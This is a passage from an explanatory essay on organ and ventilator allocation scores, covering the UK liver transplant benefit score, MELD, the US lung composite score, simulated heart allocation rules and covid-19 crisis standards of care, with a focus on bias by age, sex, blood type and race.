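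The later record is more mixed. The table covers adults on the ordinary list for a year after they joined. Each year in the table starts on 20 March.

| Joined the list | Transplanted within a year | Died or removed as too ill within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% |
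| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% |

Deaths and removals nearly halved in the first year, rose during the pandemic, and have since settled somewhat below the old level. The improvement is smaller after two years on the list, by which point 11% to 12% of patients who joined in 2021/22 or 2022/23 had died or become too ill, compared with 12% to 14% before the scheme. Fewer patients now get a liver within a year, partly because the list has grown. It had 530 people in 2017, and NHS Blood and Transplant put it at 781 in 2025. The score deserves credit for keeping deaths slightly below the old rate despite the longer list.

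It is hard to tell how much the score itself contributed to the gains, because national sharing of livers began on the same day and would alone have helped very ill patients in areas with few donors. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, suspect that the gains came from national sharing and a better measure of need, rather than from predicting survival after surgery.

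### Patients with liver cancer

The first fault that critics documented was that having liver cancer moved patients down the list. The score has separate models for patients with and without liver cancer because the data on the two groups came from different sources. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to The Lancet by Attia, Rowe and colleagues, compared the models' predictions for patients who were otherwise alike. The models predicted that the patients with cancer would live longer without a transplant, which made their need for one look smaller.

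Narayanan and colleagues report that the score rarely allocated livers to cancer patients in its first three years. They compare this to a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had sent such patients straight to intensive care. The fault in the liver score was hard to spot by reading the formulas, since each of its two models looked reasonable by itself, and finding it required putting the same patient through both.

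The likely cause is that the two sets of records cover different kinds of patients. Many people with liver cancer join the list because of the tumour, while the rest of the liver still works fairly well. The cancer models were trained on 660 such patients, with little data on cancer patients whose livers were also failing. Raj and colleagues defended part of the pattern in a reply in The Lancet. According to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj's group argued that young cancer patients have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify making some cancer patients wait, but not predicting that a tumour prolongs life.

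On 4 October 2022, before the letter appeared, NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the models to correct the bias against cancer patients. It made a smaller change on 23 May 2023, after its monitoring committee discussed whether being in hospital should count towards a patient's score. Officials set the effect of hospital admission to zero, although the data had linked admission to survival among patients without cancer. In April 2025, patient groups were still asking whether the cancer correction had worked.

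### The effect of age

Younger patients had always waited longer for a liver, and the gap widened under the new score. Before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 the gap was 156 days, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. The headline is misleading because the gap roughly quadrupled, not the wait.

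Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of age on the TBS in The Lancet Healthy Longevity. They took blood results and ages from patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit between 2002 and 2023, of whom 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough for the UK list. They combined these with synthetic data and calculated each patient's TBS. Patients aged 60 and over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49 on any of three standard scores. The median on the UK's severity score, UKELD, was 56 in both groups.

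| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| TBS | 706 | 1,317 |

Nearly all of the age gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by 598 days between the groups. Predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days, because the score stops counting at five years and most patients of any age live that long after the operation. Centres also list only patients who are likely to survive five years. The score therefore ranks people mostly by need, although officials chose it because it balanced need against outcome.

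Attia and colleagues found that older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer even with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which means very severe disease. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough however ill they were. The modelling suggests this is an exaggeration, though only a small one for many of his patients.

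It is unclear whether older patients really are in so much more danger than younger ones. Because the sickest patients receive transplants first, the records contain little about how long they would have lived without one. Attia and colleagues warn that biases in the waiting-list data and the short follow-up may make the predicted benefits inaccurate. If the models underestimate older patients' survival on the list, the age gap is partly a mistake, and correcting it would save years of life. If the models are right, officials have to choose between saving fewer years of life and leaving younger patients at a disadvantage.

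In 2015 a patient group warned officials that a five-year cap would understate young adults' gains and ignore how many years a young person loses by dying. It also said that children had priority for some livers, while young adults had to compete with everyone else. The designers kept to five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available.

Some doctors add an argument about responsibility. Trivedi and Heaton both say that younger patients were often born with liver disease or developed it early, while older patients' disease more often comes from drinking or other habits. Responsibility is a weak basis for a formula, because many older patients did nothing to cause their disease, and officials would have to decide how much blame a drinker deserves. Younger patients' claim to more years of life is strong enough without this argument.

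### The defence of the score

Olive McGowan, chief nurse of NHS Blood and Transplant, responded to the criticism by telling the BBC that the service must prevent patients from dying on the list and treat those most in need. Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, said that adjusting the score for one group would disadvantage another, which is true while the supply of livers is fixed.

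The results by age are a better defence of the new scheme. After 2018, as livers moved from younger to older patients, the death rate on the waiting list evened out across age groups, according to Attia and colleagues. The new scheme was arguably fairer than the old one if fairness is measured by the chance of dying while waiting, but less fair if it is measured by the time spent waiting.

But this is a defence of ranking patients by need, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* tells the public that the scheme should increase the number of life-years gained from transplants. A score that ranks a 65-year-old who would gain 11 years above a 30-year-old who would gain 24 can be defended on the ground that the 30-year-old will get another chance, but not as a measure of who would gain the most life.

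Death rates also leave out what waiting is like, because a patient who survives the wait counts as a success however ill they were. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient organisations to the official review of the scheme, quotes people who had been too ill to work for years, and one who had planned suicide after two years on the list. The charities asked officials to include quality of life in the score, but accepted that it is hard to compare between diseases.

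PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease that scars the bile ducts and usually appears in a person's twenties or thirties. The score's treatment of age therefore also disadvantaged people with this disease. In the launch slides, an example patient with PSC scored 304 days and one with a different bile-duct disease scored 690 days, although the two may have differed in other ways. Some PSC patients received a liver only because their centre chose them for one from a donor whose heart had stopped. PSC Support calls this route a lifeline, but it is an odd outcome because these livers are more likely to fail and the patients have the longest lives ahead of them.

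### Changing the score

One way to repair the score is to remove age, so that the software predicts almost the same waiting-list survival for a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old with the same disease and blood results. But if age does predict death, the score would become less accurate, and more older patients would probably die waiting. Narayanan and colleagues also object that removing sensitive facts from a model usually fails to remove bias and often backfires, though they concede that this option may be easier to defend to non-experts. They suggest collecting better data, or setting the age mix of recipients that society wants and optimizing the score within that limit, much as Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis did for kidneys.

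NHS Blood and Transplant set up a committee to review the whole scheme, and the committee's draft went further than a repair. The charity's response to that draft, PSC Support's *NLOS*, sets out the main recommendations:

- a score based on need, with quality of life and further clinical facts added to UKELD;
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable;
- an appeals process, to start immediately;
- a public tool for calculating scores;
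- one system for all diseases, with standard extra points for diagnoses that the score serves badly.

The appeals process and the public tool matter because they help patients understand and challenge their scores. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, learned by accident that a score was deciding her place. Her doctors could not override it, and she had nowhere to appeal. She understood how it treated age only after finding a web calculator that a surgeon had built. Patients who can calculate their scores can also find faults in the scoring, as the cancer case showed. For the same reason, PSC Support wants centres to keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts stopped, until the new system has proved fair.

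Allocating livers by need instead of benefit would lose few patient-years. In the designers' own simulation, allocation by need achieved 98.6% of the patient-years that allocation by benefit did. The change would also be more honest about what the present score does. But it might not help younger patients, because older patients will still come first if age stays in the prediction of survival without a transplant. The recommendation on age will therefore help Farah more than the change of aim.

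The word "unadjusted" leaves the designers several options. They could remove age altogether, cap its effect, or keep it and add points for younger patients. Removing age would change the prediction itself. Adding points would leave the prediction accurate and make the preference for younger patients visible, which seems better if officials want the public to be able to debate that preference.

According to PSC Support, the review noted that adjustments experts had already agreed were still waiting to be made after more than five years. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe co-authored both of the critical studies by Attia. NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) said that its statisticians were helping to evaluate and carry out the changes. No start date for a new scheme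 appears to have been announced in 2026, and the TBS still seems to be in use.

### Women and the American score

Most countries already rank liver patients by need, as *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* notes, usually with a score called the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD). The US adopted it in 2002. MELD predicts a patient's risk of dying within three months without a transplant. It ignores age and survival after surgery and isn't designed to save the most life-years, but it still gave women a lower chance of getting a liver than equally ill men.

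The original score uses three blood tests:

*MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, bilirubin is a waste product that a healthy liver clears, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. In 2016 the US added blood sodium to the score. The score uses creatinine as a sign of kidney failure, a common and dangerous complication of liver disease, but this can disadvantage women. Women have less muscle on average and so produce less creatinine, which can make a woman's kidneys look healthier than a man's when they are equally damaged.

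The size of the effect can be estimated from the 2009 kidney equation given earlier. A 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5 has an eGFR of about 54. A woman of the same age has that eGFR at a creatinine of only 1.18. If their other results are identical, she scores about 2.3 points lower on MELD, although her kidneys work no better than his. He gets the offer first because the list runs from the highest score down.

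*Disparities in Liver Transplantation Before and After Introduction of the MELD Score* (Moylan et al., 2008) found in US records that, under MELD, women had about 30% lower odds than men of getting a transplant within three years, and about 30% higher odds of dying or becoming too ill for surgery. Creatinine explains only part of these differences. Women are smaller on average, and surgeons can't put a large man's liver into a small patient. American patients with liver cancer, most of them men, also get a standard score in place of the calculated one, which has often put them ahead of patients with failing livers.

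In July 2023 the US switched to MELD 3.0, which gives women an extra 1.33 points, adds albumin (a protein made by the liver), and caps creatinine at 3.0 instead of 4.0. W. Ray Kim and colleagues developed the formula in *MELD 3.0* (2021), using the records of patients who joined the US waiting list between 2016 and 2018. They fitted the extra points to deaths on the list, so the 1.33 is an estimate of how much the other test results understated women's risk, not a preference for women.

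In tests, the new score was a modest improvement. The C-index rose from 0.862 to 0.869. A net 8.8% of patients who had died waiting would have moved into a higher score band, with a better chance of a transplant, and the change was larger for women. In a simulation of the national list, deaths fell by 0.8%, from 7,850 to 7,788. These figures predate the switch in July 2023, and women's transplant rate since then is a more direct test.

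The new formula adds the same 1.33 points for every woman, although the use of creatinine lowers the scores of women with healthy kidneys less than those of women with failing kidneys. The addition is right on average, at least for the patients in Kim's data, but women whose kidneys are failing still score somewhat too low. In the example above, the woman remains about 1.3 points behind the man if both have normal albumin, because creatinine now has a larger multiplier (11.14).

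Researchers have also tried to correct the kidney measurement directly, with a score called GEMA-Na that replaces creatinine with an estimate of kidney function adjusted for sex. *Excluding Ascites From the GEMA‐Na Score Does Not Impact Outcome Predictions* examined 15,391 liver patients in the UK, Spain and Australia, and found that the score predicts outcomes equally well when it leaves out ascites, or fluid in the abdomen, which doctors judge by eye or scan. Removing this subjective entry makes the score harder to manipulate and easier to check.

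British designers will face the same problem if they move to a need-based score. Women made up a third of the patients listed in the UK between 2010 and 2020. UKELD also includes creatinine but gives it much less weight, so a creatinine of 1.18 rather than 1.5 lowers a woman's score by only about a third of a point. The current TBS may treat women worse than its first version did. The launch slides listed sex among the factors in both survival models, but the 2025 policy does not, so a man and a woman with the same creatinine are now scored as equally ill.

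The summary of the ninety-month review compares patients by year, age, disease and transplant centre, but not by sex or ethnic group. The weight limit could also disadvantage women, since the TBS never considers a 55 kg patient for a liver from a donor above 75 kg. The limit also rules out livers from small donors for heavy patients, so its effect depends on how donors' weights compare with those of the people waiting. NHS Blood and Transplant has the records needed to measure this effect.

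## Weighing equity against life-years for lungs and hearts

The UK liver score compares two survival predictions, and separate rules cover children and rare diseases. The US lung score instead combines points for survival with points for being a child, being hard to match and being close to the donor, so officials have had to decide how many days of life each of these is worth. The US may adopt a similar score for heart patients. A group at Carnegie Mellon University has simulated what that would do and asked people how they would weigh the aims.

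### The 2005 lung score

Until 2005, American lungs went mainly to whoever had waited longest. That suited people with emphysema, who can live for years with failing lungs. It suited people with pulmonary fibrosis badly, because the scarring in their lungs can kill them within months. The lung allocation score replaced waiting time with two predictions:

*Score = 100 × (P − 2W + 730) ÷ 1,095*

Here *P* is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the first year after a transplant, and *W* is the number in the next year without one. The benefit is *P* − *W*. The designers subtracted *W* a second time to favour urgent patients, and the other numbers only rescale the result to run from 0 to 100.

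Suppose Hana, who is 62 and has pulmonary fibrosis, would live 200 days of the next year without a transplant and 310 with one. Ivan, who is 45 and has emphysema, would live 320 days without and 330 with. Hana scores 58 and Ivan 38. Ivan may gain several years of life in the longer term, but the score counts only the first year after transplant. *W* also varies much more between patients than *P* does, so the score ranked people largely by need.

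Deaths on the waiting list fell, and pulmonary fibrosis overtook emphysema as the most common reason for a lung transplant. People with high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs benefited least. Before 2005, Black candidates had been more likely than White candidates to die or become too ill for surgery while waiting. That gap closed under the score, but a new one opened between women and men. As with livers, women are less often large enough to receive a big donor's organ.

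The score ranked patients only within fixed groups. In its last years, lungs went first to patients of the donor's own blood type within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, so a very ill patient a mile outside that circle came after a much healthier one inside it.

### Putting every aim into one total

The composite allocation score removed those boundaries on 9 March 2023. The weights below come from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025). The last column, calculated from these weights, shows how much expected survival after surgery earns the same number of points.

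| What earns points | Maximum until May 2026 | Maximum since | Worth the same as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.6 | |
| Survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 | 5 years |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.9 | 4 years |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.7 | 1 year |
| Antibodies against many donors | 5 | 4.7 | 1 year |
| Height that few donors match | 5 | 4.7 | 1 year |
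| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.7 | 1 year |
| Closeness to the donor | 10 | 15 | 2 years, now 3.2 |

The two survival terms originally worked like this:

*Urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − W/365) − 1) ÷ 24*

*Survival points = 25 × Q ÷ 1,826*

*Q* is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the first five years after surgery, so every 73 days adds one point. Urgency points rise steeply as life expectancy shortens, from 3.4 for someone with 200 days to live to 19 for someone with 30 days. Neither prediction now uses lung function, so the race-specific values described earlier matter mainly for referral and listing.

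If *Q* is 1,300 days for Hana and 1,500 for Ivan, the two terms together give her 21.2 points and him 21.0. Her 20-point lead on the old score is almost gone because the new score counts her urgency once instead of twice and gives Ivan credit for years two to five.

Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct lung transplantation at Tampa General Hospital, object to this in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. They write that about 48% of US candidates are 60 or older, and that older people with fibrosis lose points for shorter survival although a transplant helps them substantially. Shorter survival is a good reason to lose points if the aim is to save the most years. But survival after surgery was by far the weaker of the old score's two predictions, and equal weights give it more influence.

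Neeraj Sinha, who works for a member institution of the network, makes nearly the opposite complaint in the same consultation. He argues that the score still gives priority to the sickest candidates without limit, even when they are too ill to benefit much. Unlike the life-years formula, the composite score never subtracts survival without a transplant from survival with one, so it doesn't measure what a patient would gain.

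### Where the weights came from

OPTN sorted the criteria into five goals and asked the public to help weigh them. Participants saw pairs of criteria, such as blood type and distance, and chose which mattered more if everything else was equal. The analytic hierarchy process turns such choices into weights.

Maryam Valapour and colleagues simulated six sets of weights and compared them with the old rules, using patients on the list in 2018 and 2019. Waiting-list deaths fell by 36% to 47%, according to Physician's Weekly, and they fell most when distance counted for less and urgency for more. Overall measures of equity improved under all six.

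After a year of the real policy, the death rate on the waiting list fell by 29%, from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years, and the transplant rate rose from 281 to 327, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent*. These improvements were large, though smaller than the simulation's. The score doesn't account for all of the improvement, because surgeons were also using more lungs from donors whose hearts had stopped.

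### Blood type O

As with hearts, type O patients can normally receive only type O lungs, which patients with other blood types can also use. Under the old rules, if Hana had type O blood and Ivan had type A, she would have come ahead of him for any type O lungs within 250 miles, even if his score was higher. The composite score replaced that priority with a few points for type O patients.

Suppose 100 patients with type O blood and 100 with other types are waiting, and 50 type O lungs and 50 others arrive. If blood type has no effect on rank, the O patients get about half of the O lungs and none of the others, so they receive about 25 transplants and everyone else receives about 75. The example exaggerates the gap over time, because O patients who are passed over become sicker and move up the list, but some die before they do.

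The simulations behind the policy had not shown the problem. In July 2023, four months after the launch, officials found that the model hadn't screened out incompatible blood types, according to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*, so simulated type O patients could receive lungs that real type O patients could not use. The network's board changed the scale on 22 September, and the new points took effect five days later: 5 for type O, 2.24 for B, 0.30 for A and none for AB.

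The correction is large enough that a type O patient can now rank equally with a type A patient who would live 343 days longer in the first five years after surgery. A patient whose antibodies rule out half of all donors, roughly the share that type O rules out, gets only 0.45 points. Officials seem to have set the points for type O to undo a measured loss, rather than deriving them from a principle about hard-to-match patients.

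OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* reports that lung transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6% in the first three months after the correction. OPTN (2025) compared the first two years after the correction with the two years before the composite score. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly for types O and B, and transplant rates rose for every type, but least for O. Type O patients are therefore better off than under the old rules but further behind everyone else. That outcome would be acceptable under a max-min standard but not under demographic parity.

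### Miles against years

The lung committee planned a further change to help type O patients in 2025. Federal officials had noticed that organ recovery organisations were more often offering lungs to patients out of order, and linked this to the new score. OPTN's 2021 proposal had predicted fewer flights, but the score spread lungs over wider areas. The board decided to reduce the logistical burden before addressing blood type, because out-of-order offers can defeat any correction built into the list. In November 2025 it took emergency action to raise the weight on closeness from 10 to 15 points and cut the other weights in proportion. The change took effect on 7 May 2026 and expires after a year unless the board adopts it permanently.

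In addition to the five points, the board adopted a much steeper distance formula. Under the old formula, being 1,000 nautical miles from the donor instead of 400 lowered a patient's score by 1.3 points. It now lowers the score by 9 points, the equivalent of almost two years of expected survival. Suppose Hana is 1,000 nautical miles from an O donor and Ivan is 400.

| Points | Hana, before | Ivan, before | Hana, now | Ivan, now |
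|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 3.4 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Survival after surgery | 17.8 | 20.5 | 16.8 | 19.4 |
| Blood type | 5.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Closeness | 7.2 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 12.8 |
| Total (rounded) | 33.4 | 29.8 | 28.5 | 32.9 |

Hana loses her place even though her blood-type points have barely changed. A Cleveland Clinic study, reported by RT Magazine, similarly found that candidates who are hard to match, such as those with type O blood, lost the most priority.

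The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, says the lung committee unanimously opposed the change and objects that the board skipped the usual public comment beforehand. An anonymous transplant doctor wrote that closer scrutiny had already brought out-of-order offers back down to their earlier level. If so, the board accepted the change's drawbacks to address a problem that enforcement was already solving. Its best defence is that a lung given out of order also bypasses the equity points, but that justifies the change only if the steeper formula makes out-of-order allocation less common.

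### Giving each heart to whoever gains most

US heart allocation still uses tiers. Since October 2018, an adult's status, from 1 to 6, has depended mainly on the treatment keeping them alive. Status, blood match and distance combine into 68 tiers, and within a tier the patient who has waited longest comes first. Doctors can raise a patient's priority by choosing a more intensive treatment. After the 2018 change, use of balloon pumps that support the heart rose from 3.9% to 8.8%, according to the National Academies.

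Anagnostides and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon simulated heart allocation under different rules, using the donors and patients of early 2019. Their main alternative gives each heart to the compatible patient with the largest predicted gain, which is predicted graft survival minus predicted survival on the list. This rule resembles the UK liver score but has no five-year limit. They also tested two small amendments to the current tiers. The table shows their combined results for January to March.

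| Rule | Predicted life-years gained |
|---|---|
| Current tiers | 3,052 |
| Current tiers, with ties broken by predicted gain | 3,358 |
| Current tiers, without transplants predicted to shorten life | 3,820 |
| Current tiers with both amendments | 4,347 |
| Largest predicted gain | 4,599 |

The largest-gain rule added 50% more life-years than the current tiers. The two amendments achieved 84% of that improvement while keeping the tiers.

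There is reason to doubt the size of the gap, though, because the simulation has two weaknesses that favour passing over the sickest. It found that the current rules often give hearts to people who would live longer without one. Some of these transplants may be mistakes, but, as with livers, the sickest patients usually get a transplant quickly, so a model can easily overestimate how long they would have lived without one. The simulator also assumed that patients who got a heart in reality, but would not under the new rule, stay stable while waiting.

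Distance mattered as much for hearts as for lungs. Allowing hearts to travel 1,000 nautical miles instead of 500 raised the total by about 20%. If centres had accepted every offer, the total would have risen by about 23%.

### Type O again

In February the same group published a longer comparison. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation*, simulated April to December 2019 and added a composite score for hearts. The network hasn't set weights for such a score, so they chose the ones that saved the most years. These are the average life-years gained per month:

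| Rule | Life-years per month |
|---|---|
| Current tiers | 1,422 |
| Composite score | 2,354 |
| Largest predicted gain | 3,280 |
| Largest gain, adjusted for future matches | 3,302 |
| Perfect foresight | 3,475 |

The composite score did far worse than the largest-gain rule because it adds up points for a patient's characteristics without using the predicted gain. The adjusted rule uses a neural network trained to copy an algorithm with perfect foresight, so it learned when to save a heart for someone who is hard to match. It added 22 life-years a month, an increase of less than 1%.

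The absolute figures are uncertain, and the ranking of the rules is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. For the same nine months, also with every offer accepted, the group's earlier study put the largest-gain rule's average at 1,954 years a month, compared with 3,280 in the later study. The earlier study used median predicted survival and the later one used expected survival, which may explain much of the difference.

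Patients with type O blood had the lowest transplant rates and the highest death rates under every rule, including the one with perfect foresight. AB patients, who can take any heart, had the highest transplant rates. The composite score widened their advantage most, and death rates for types A and B rose. The adjusted rule made outcomes more even among types A, B and AB, but type O patients still fared worse.

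Part of this is unavoidable, since O patients are the largest group on the list and can use only O hearts. But a rule's designers can decide how many O hearts go to other patients, as the lung correction shows. A heart score with weights tuned only for life-years would probably repeat the mistake of 2023.

None of these simulation studies reported results by race. Anagnostides and colleagues wrote that maximising life-years probably does not always align with fairness between ethnic groups, and suggested max-min fairness as one alternative. Type O blood is more common among Hispanic and Black Americans than among White Americans, so the gap between blood types alone is likely to produce a gap between ethnic groups.

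### Asking people what they want from the system

The lung exercise asked people which characteristics should earn points. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that this confuses means with ends, because people may know that they want type O patients to do about as well as others but can't know how many points would achieve it. Even with simulations, the lung committee got the number wrong at first. The study therefore asked people to choose between results for the whole system and used a computer to find a rule that would produce the results they chose.

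Each question described two imaginary systems by the same six outcomes. In one question, one system gained 9.7 years of life per donor and gave transplants to 62.6% of patients from deprived areas, while the other gained 10.4 years and gave transplants to 57.2%. The other four outcomes also differed. Participants could choose either system or say they were too close to call. The software began with every possible set of weights for the six outcomes, discarded the sets that conflicted with each answer, and chose the next question to narrow down the rest. It needed about 40 questions per person.

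The average weights are below, with simulated results for April to December 2019. "Deprived" means living in an area that scores at least 80 on an index of economic distress. "Hard to match" means having type O blood or antibodies against more than half of donors.

| Outcome | Weight | Current tiers | Largest gain | Rule built from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
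| One-year survival of patients without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Patients transplanted within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, deprived patients | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |

The largest-gain rule was slightly better for deprived patients than the current tiers and worse for hard-to-match ones. The rule built from the weights was better for both groups. Compared with the largest-gain rule, it raised the transplant rate of deprived patients by 5.4 percentage points and produced 0.11 fewer life-years per donor, a loss of about 1%.

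The study's questions present such figures as annual totals. Each year, the new rule would mean about 54 more transplants for deprived patients and 80 more for hard-to-match patients, though some patients are in both groups. It would also save about 380 fewer years of life annually, out of more than 35,000.

The weights apply to the full range of each outcome in the study, which is 5 to 22 life-years per donor and a transplant rate of 20% to 80% for deprived patients. One extra life-year per donor is therefore worth about 14.5 percentage points on that rate. Participants would have accepted a loss of 0.11 life-years per donor in return for a gain of 1.6 points for deprived patients, and the actual gain was more than three times as large.

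The meaning of the weights also depends on the ranges. No real rule comes near 22 years per donor, and survival without a transplant barely differed between the rules, so the second-largest weight had almost no effect on which rule did best. The main result, that the current tiers achieve 66% of the best possible value and the new rule 95%, also depends on where each scale starts, so the gaps between the rules are more informative than those percentages.

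### How much the weights can bear

The survey went to members of academic communities. Only 26 people finished it, and another 22 quit after about eight questions on average. Of the 26, fourteen had doctorates, one lived in the American South, and none gave their race as Black. A group with more patients or more people from deprived areas might well choose different weights.

The participants also disagreed with each other. The weight on hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people cared about it a lot while most hardly cared at all. Averaging hides that disagreement, and Zilberstein and colleagues note that people's weights could be combined in other ways. To test the learned weights, they asked each person ten more questions. The weights predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% when someone expressed a definite preference. Three language models that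 were also given participants' written explanations did no better.

The comparison with the largest-gain rule holds up fairly well despite these doubts. If the two fairness weights were only a quarter as large, and the others were raised to match, the new rule would still do better on the study's figures. People who care more about deprived patients would want a rule that goes further, and the study doesn't show how quickly the loss of life-years would then grow.

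The survival predictions are a bigger weakness, with a C-index of only 0.60 for graft survival and 0.73 for survival on the list. The loss of 0.11 years is 40 days per heart, and these models are far too imprecise to detect a difference that small between two patients. An average over thousands of transplants could still be right if the models are well calibrated. But the same predictions are used to choose the patients and to count the years, as in Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis's test of their kidney rule, so an error in them would not show up in the results.

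The study also reports no results by race or sex. Area deprivation overlaps with race in the US, but weighting for it doesn't help a Black patient in a prosperous area. The February simulation assumed that centres accept every offer, and the later one doesn't appear to model refusals either. Real centres decline most offers, and for lungs they have been less likely to accept one for a Black candidate than for a similar White one. A rule that ranks two groups equally in a simulation could therefore still give one of them fewer hearts in practice.

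## Ventilators in the covid-19 pandemic

Organs are allocated every day, so officials can spot a faulty weight from the results and change it, as they did for type O lung patients. In March 2020, by contrast, American hospitals expected to run out of ventilators within weeks. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found published guidelines in only 26 states, and these differed widely. State officials and hospitals wrote or revised their plans, known as crisis standards of care, that spring.

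### Points for organ failure and for life-limiting illness

These plans gave the sickest patients the lowest priority, whereas transplant rules often put them first. Almost everyone who needs a ventilator will die without one, so the life-years gained are roughly the chance of surviving with a ventilator multiplied by the years the patient would live afterwards. Many plans estimated these two parts separately, gave more points for a worse prognosis on each, and put patients with the fewest points first.

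The points for short-term survival came from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which doctors use to describe how ill an intensive-care patient is. It gives 0 to 4 points each for the lungs, circulation, kidneys, liver, blood clotting and consciousness, so the worst total is 24. The kidney points depend mainly on creatinine, the waste product behind the eGFR. The plan for two University of Miami hospitals, which Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, describe, is typical:

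| Points | SOFA score | Long-term illness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | None on the plan's list |
| 1 | Below 6 | |
| 2 | 6 to 8 | Likely to shorten life to under five years, such as kidney failure or moderate dementia |
| 3 | 9 to 11 | |
| 4 | 12 or more | Likely to shorten life to under one year, such as metastatic cancer |

The plan adds the two sets of points into a score from 1 to 8 and uses it to sort patients into three priority groups. Within a group, patients whose other illnesses would not slow their recovery come first, then younger patients, then essential health workers, then those with the lower exact score. A lottery settles any remaining ties. New York's guideline used SOFA without the long-term points. It also required doctors to score patients again after a trial period and withdraw the ventilator from some who were not improving.

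Suppose Julia and Karl both have severe covid pneumonia, and their lungs and circulation are equally bad. Karl's kidneys are healthy. Julia's failed years ago and she is on dialysis, so her creatinine is above 5 every day, which gives her the maximum kidney points.

| | Karl | Julia |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA, all organs except kidneys | 5 | 5 |
| SOFA, kidneys | 0 | 4 |
| Points for SOFA | 1 | 3 |
| Points for long-term illness | 0 | 2 |
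| Priority score | 1 | 5 |

Julia's score is two points higher because SOFA scores her long-standing kidney failure as if it were new, and another two points higher because kidney failure shortens life. Removing either penalty would bring her score to 3, low enough for Karl's priority group. Counting an illness twice can be justified, since kidney failure can lower both the chance of leaving hospital and the number of years lived afterwards. But dialysis already does the work of Julia's kidneys, so the four SOFA points for kidney failure probably overstate her short-term danger.

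### Rules that stayed mostly on paper

Hospitals hardly ever used the scores to choose between patients. Nurses at six Boston-area hospitals scored patients in advance in April and May 2020, but the hospitals added enough beds and ventilators to treat everyone (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022, *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*). A year into the pandemic, Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores* stated that no hospital had yet had to use its plan. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) cites one case of ventilator rationing in the city in spring 2020. Idaho declared crisis standards statewide in September 2021, which let hospitals depart from usual care but doesn't show that any of them ranked patients by score.

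The evidence therefore comes from applying the rules, on paper, to patients who all received treatment. An advantage over transplant data is that researchers know whether each patient survived with a ventilator, so they can count the patients who would have died because a rule denied them one.

### Do equal scores mean equal risk?

*Equitably allocating resources during crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) compared predicted and actual hospital deaths among 113,158 Black and White patients with sepsis or failing lungs at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. Of the Black patients SOFA placed in a lower-priority category, 81.6% would have been in the highest if the categories had been based on actual death rates. These misplaced patients made up 9.4% of all Black patients.

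Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, found a similar error in 111,885 intensive-care stays at 118 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. These death rates are calculated from their counts:

| SOFA score | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
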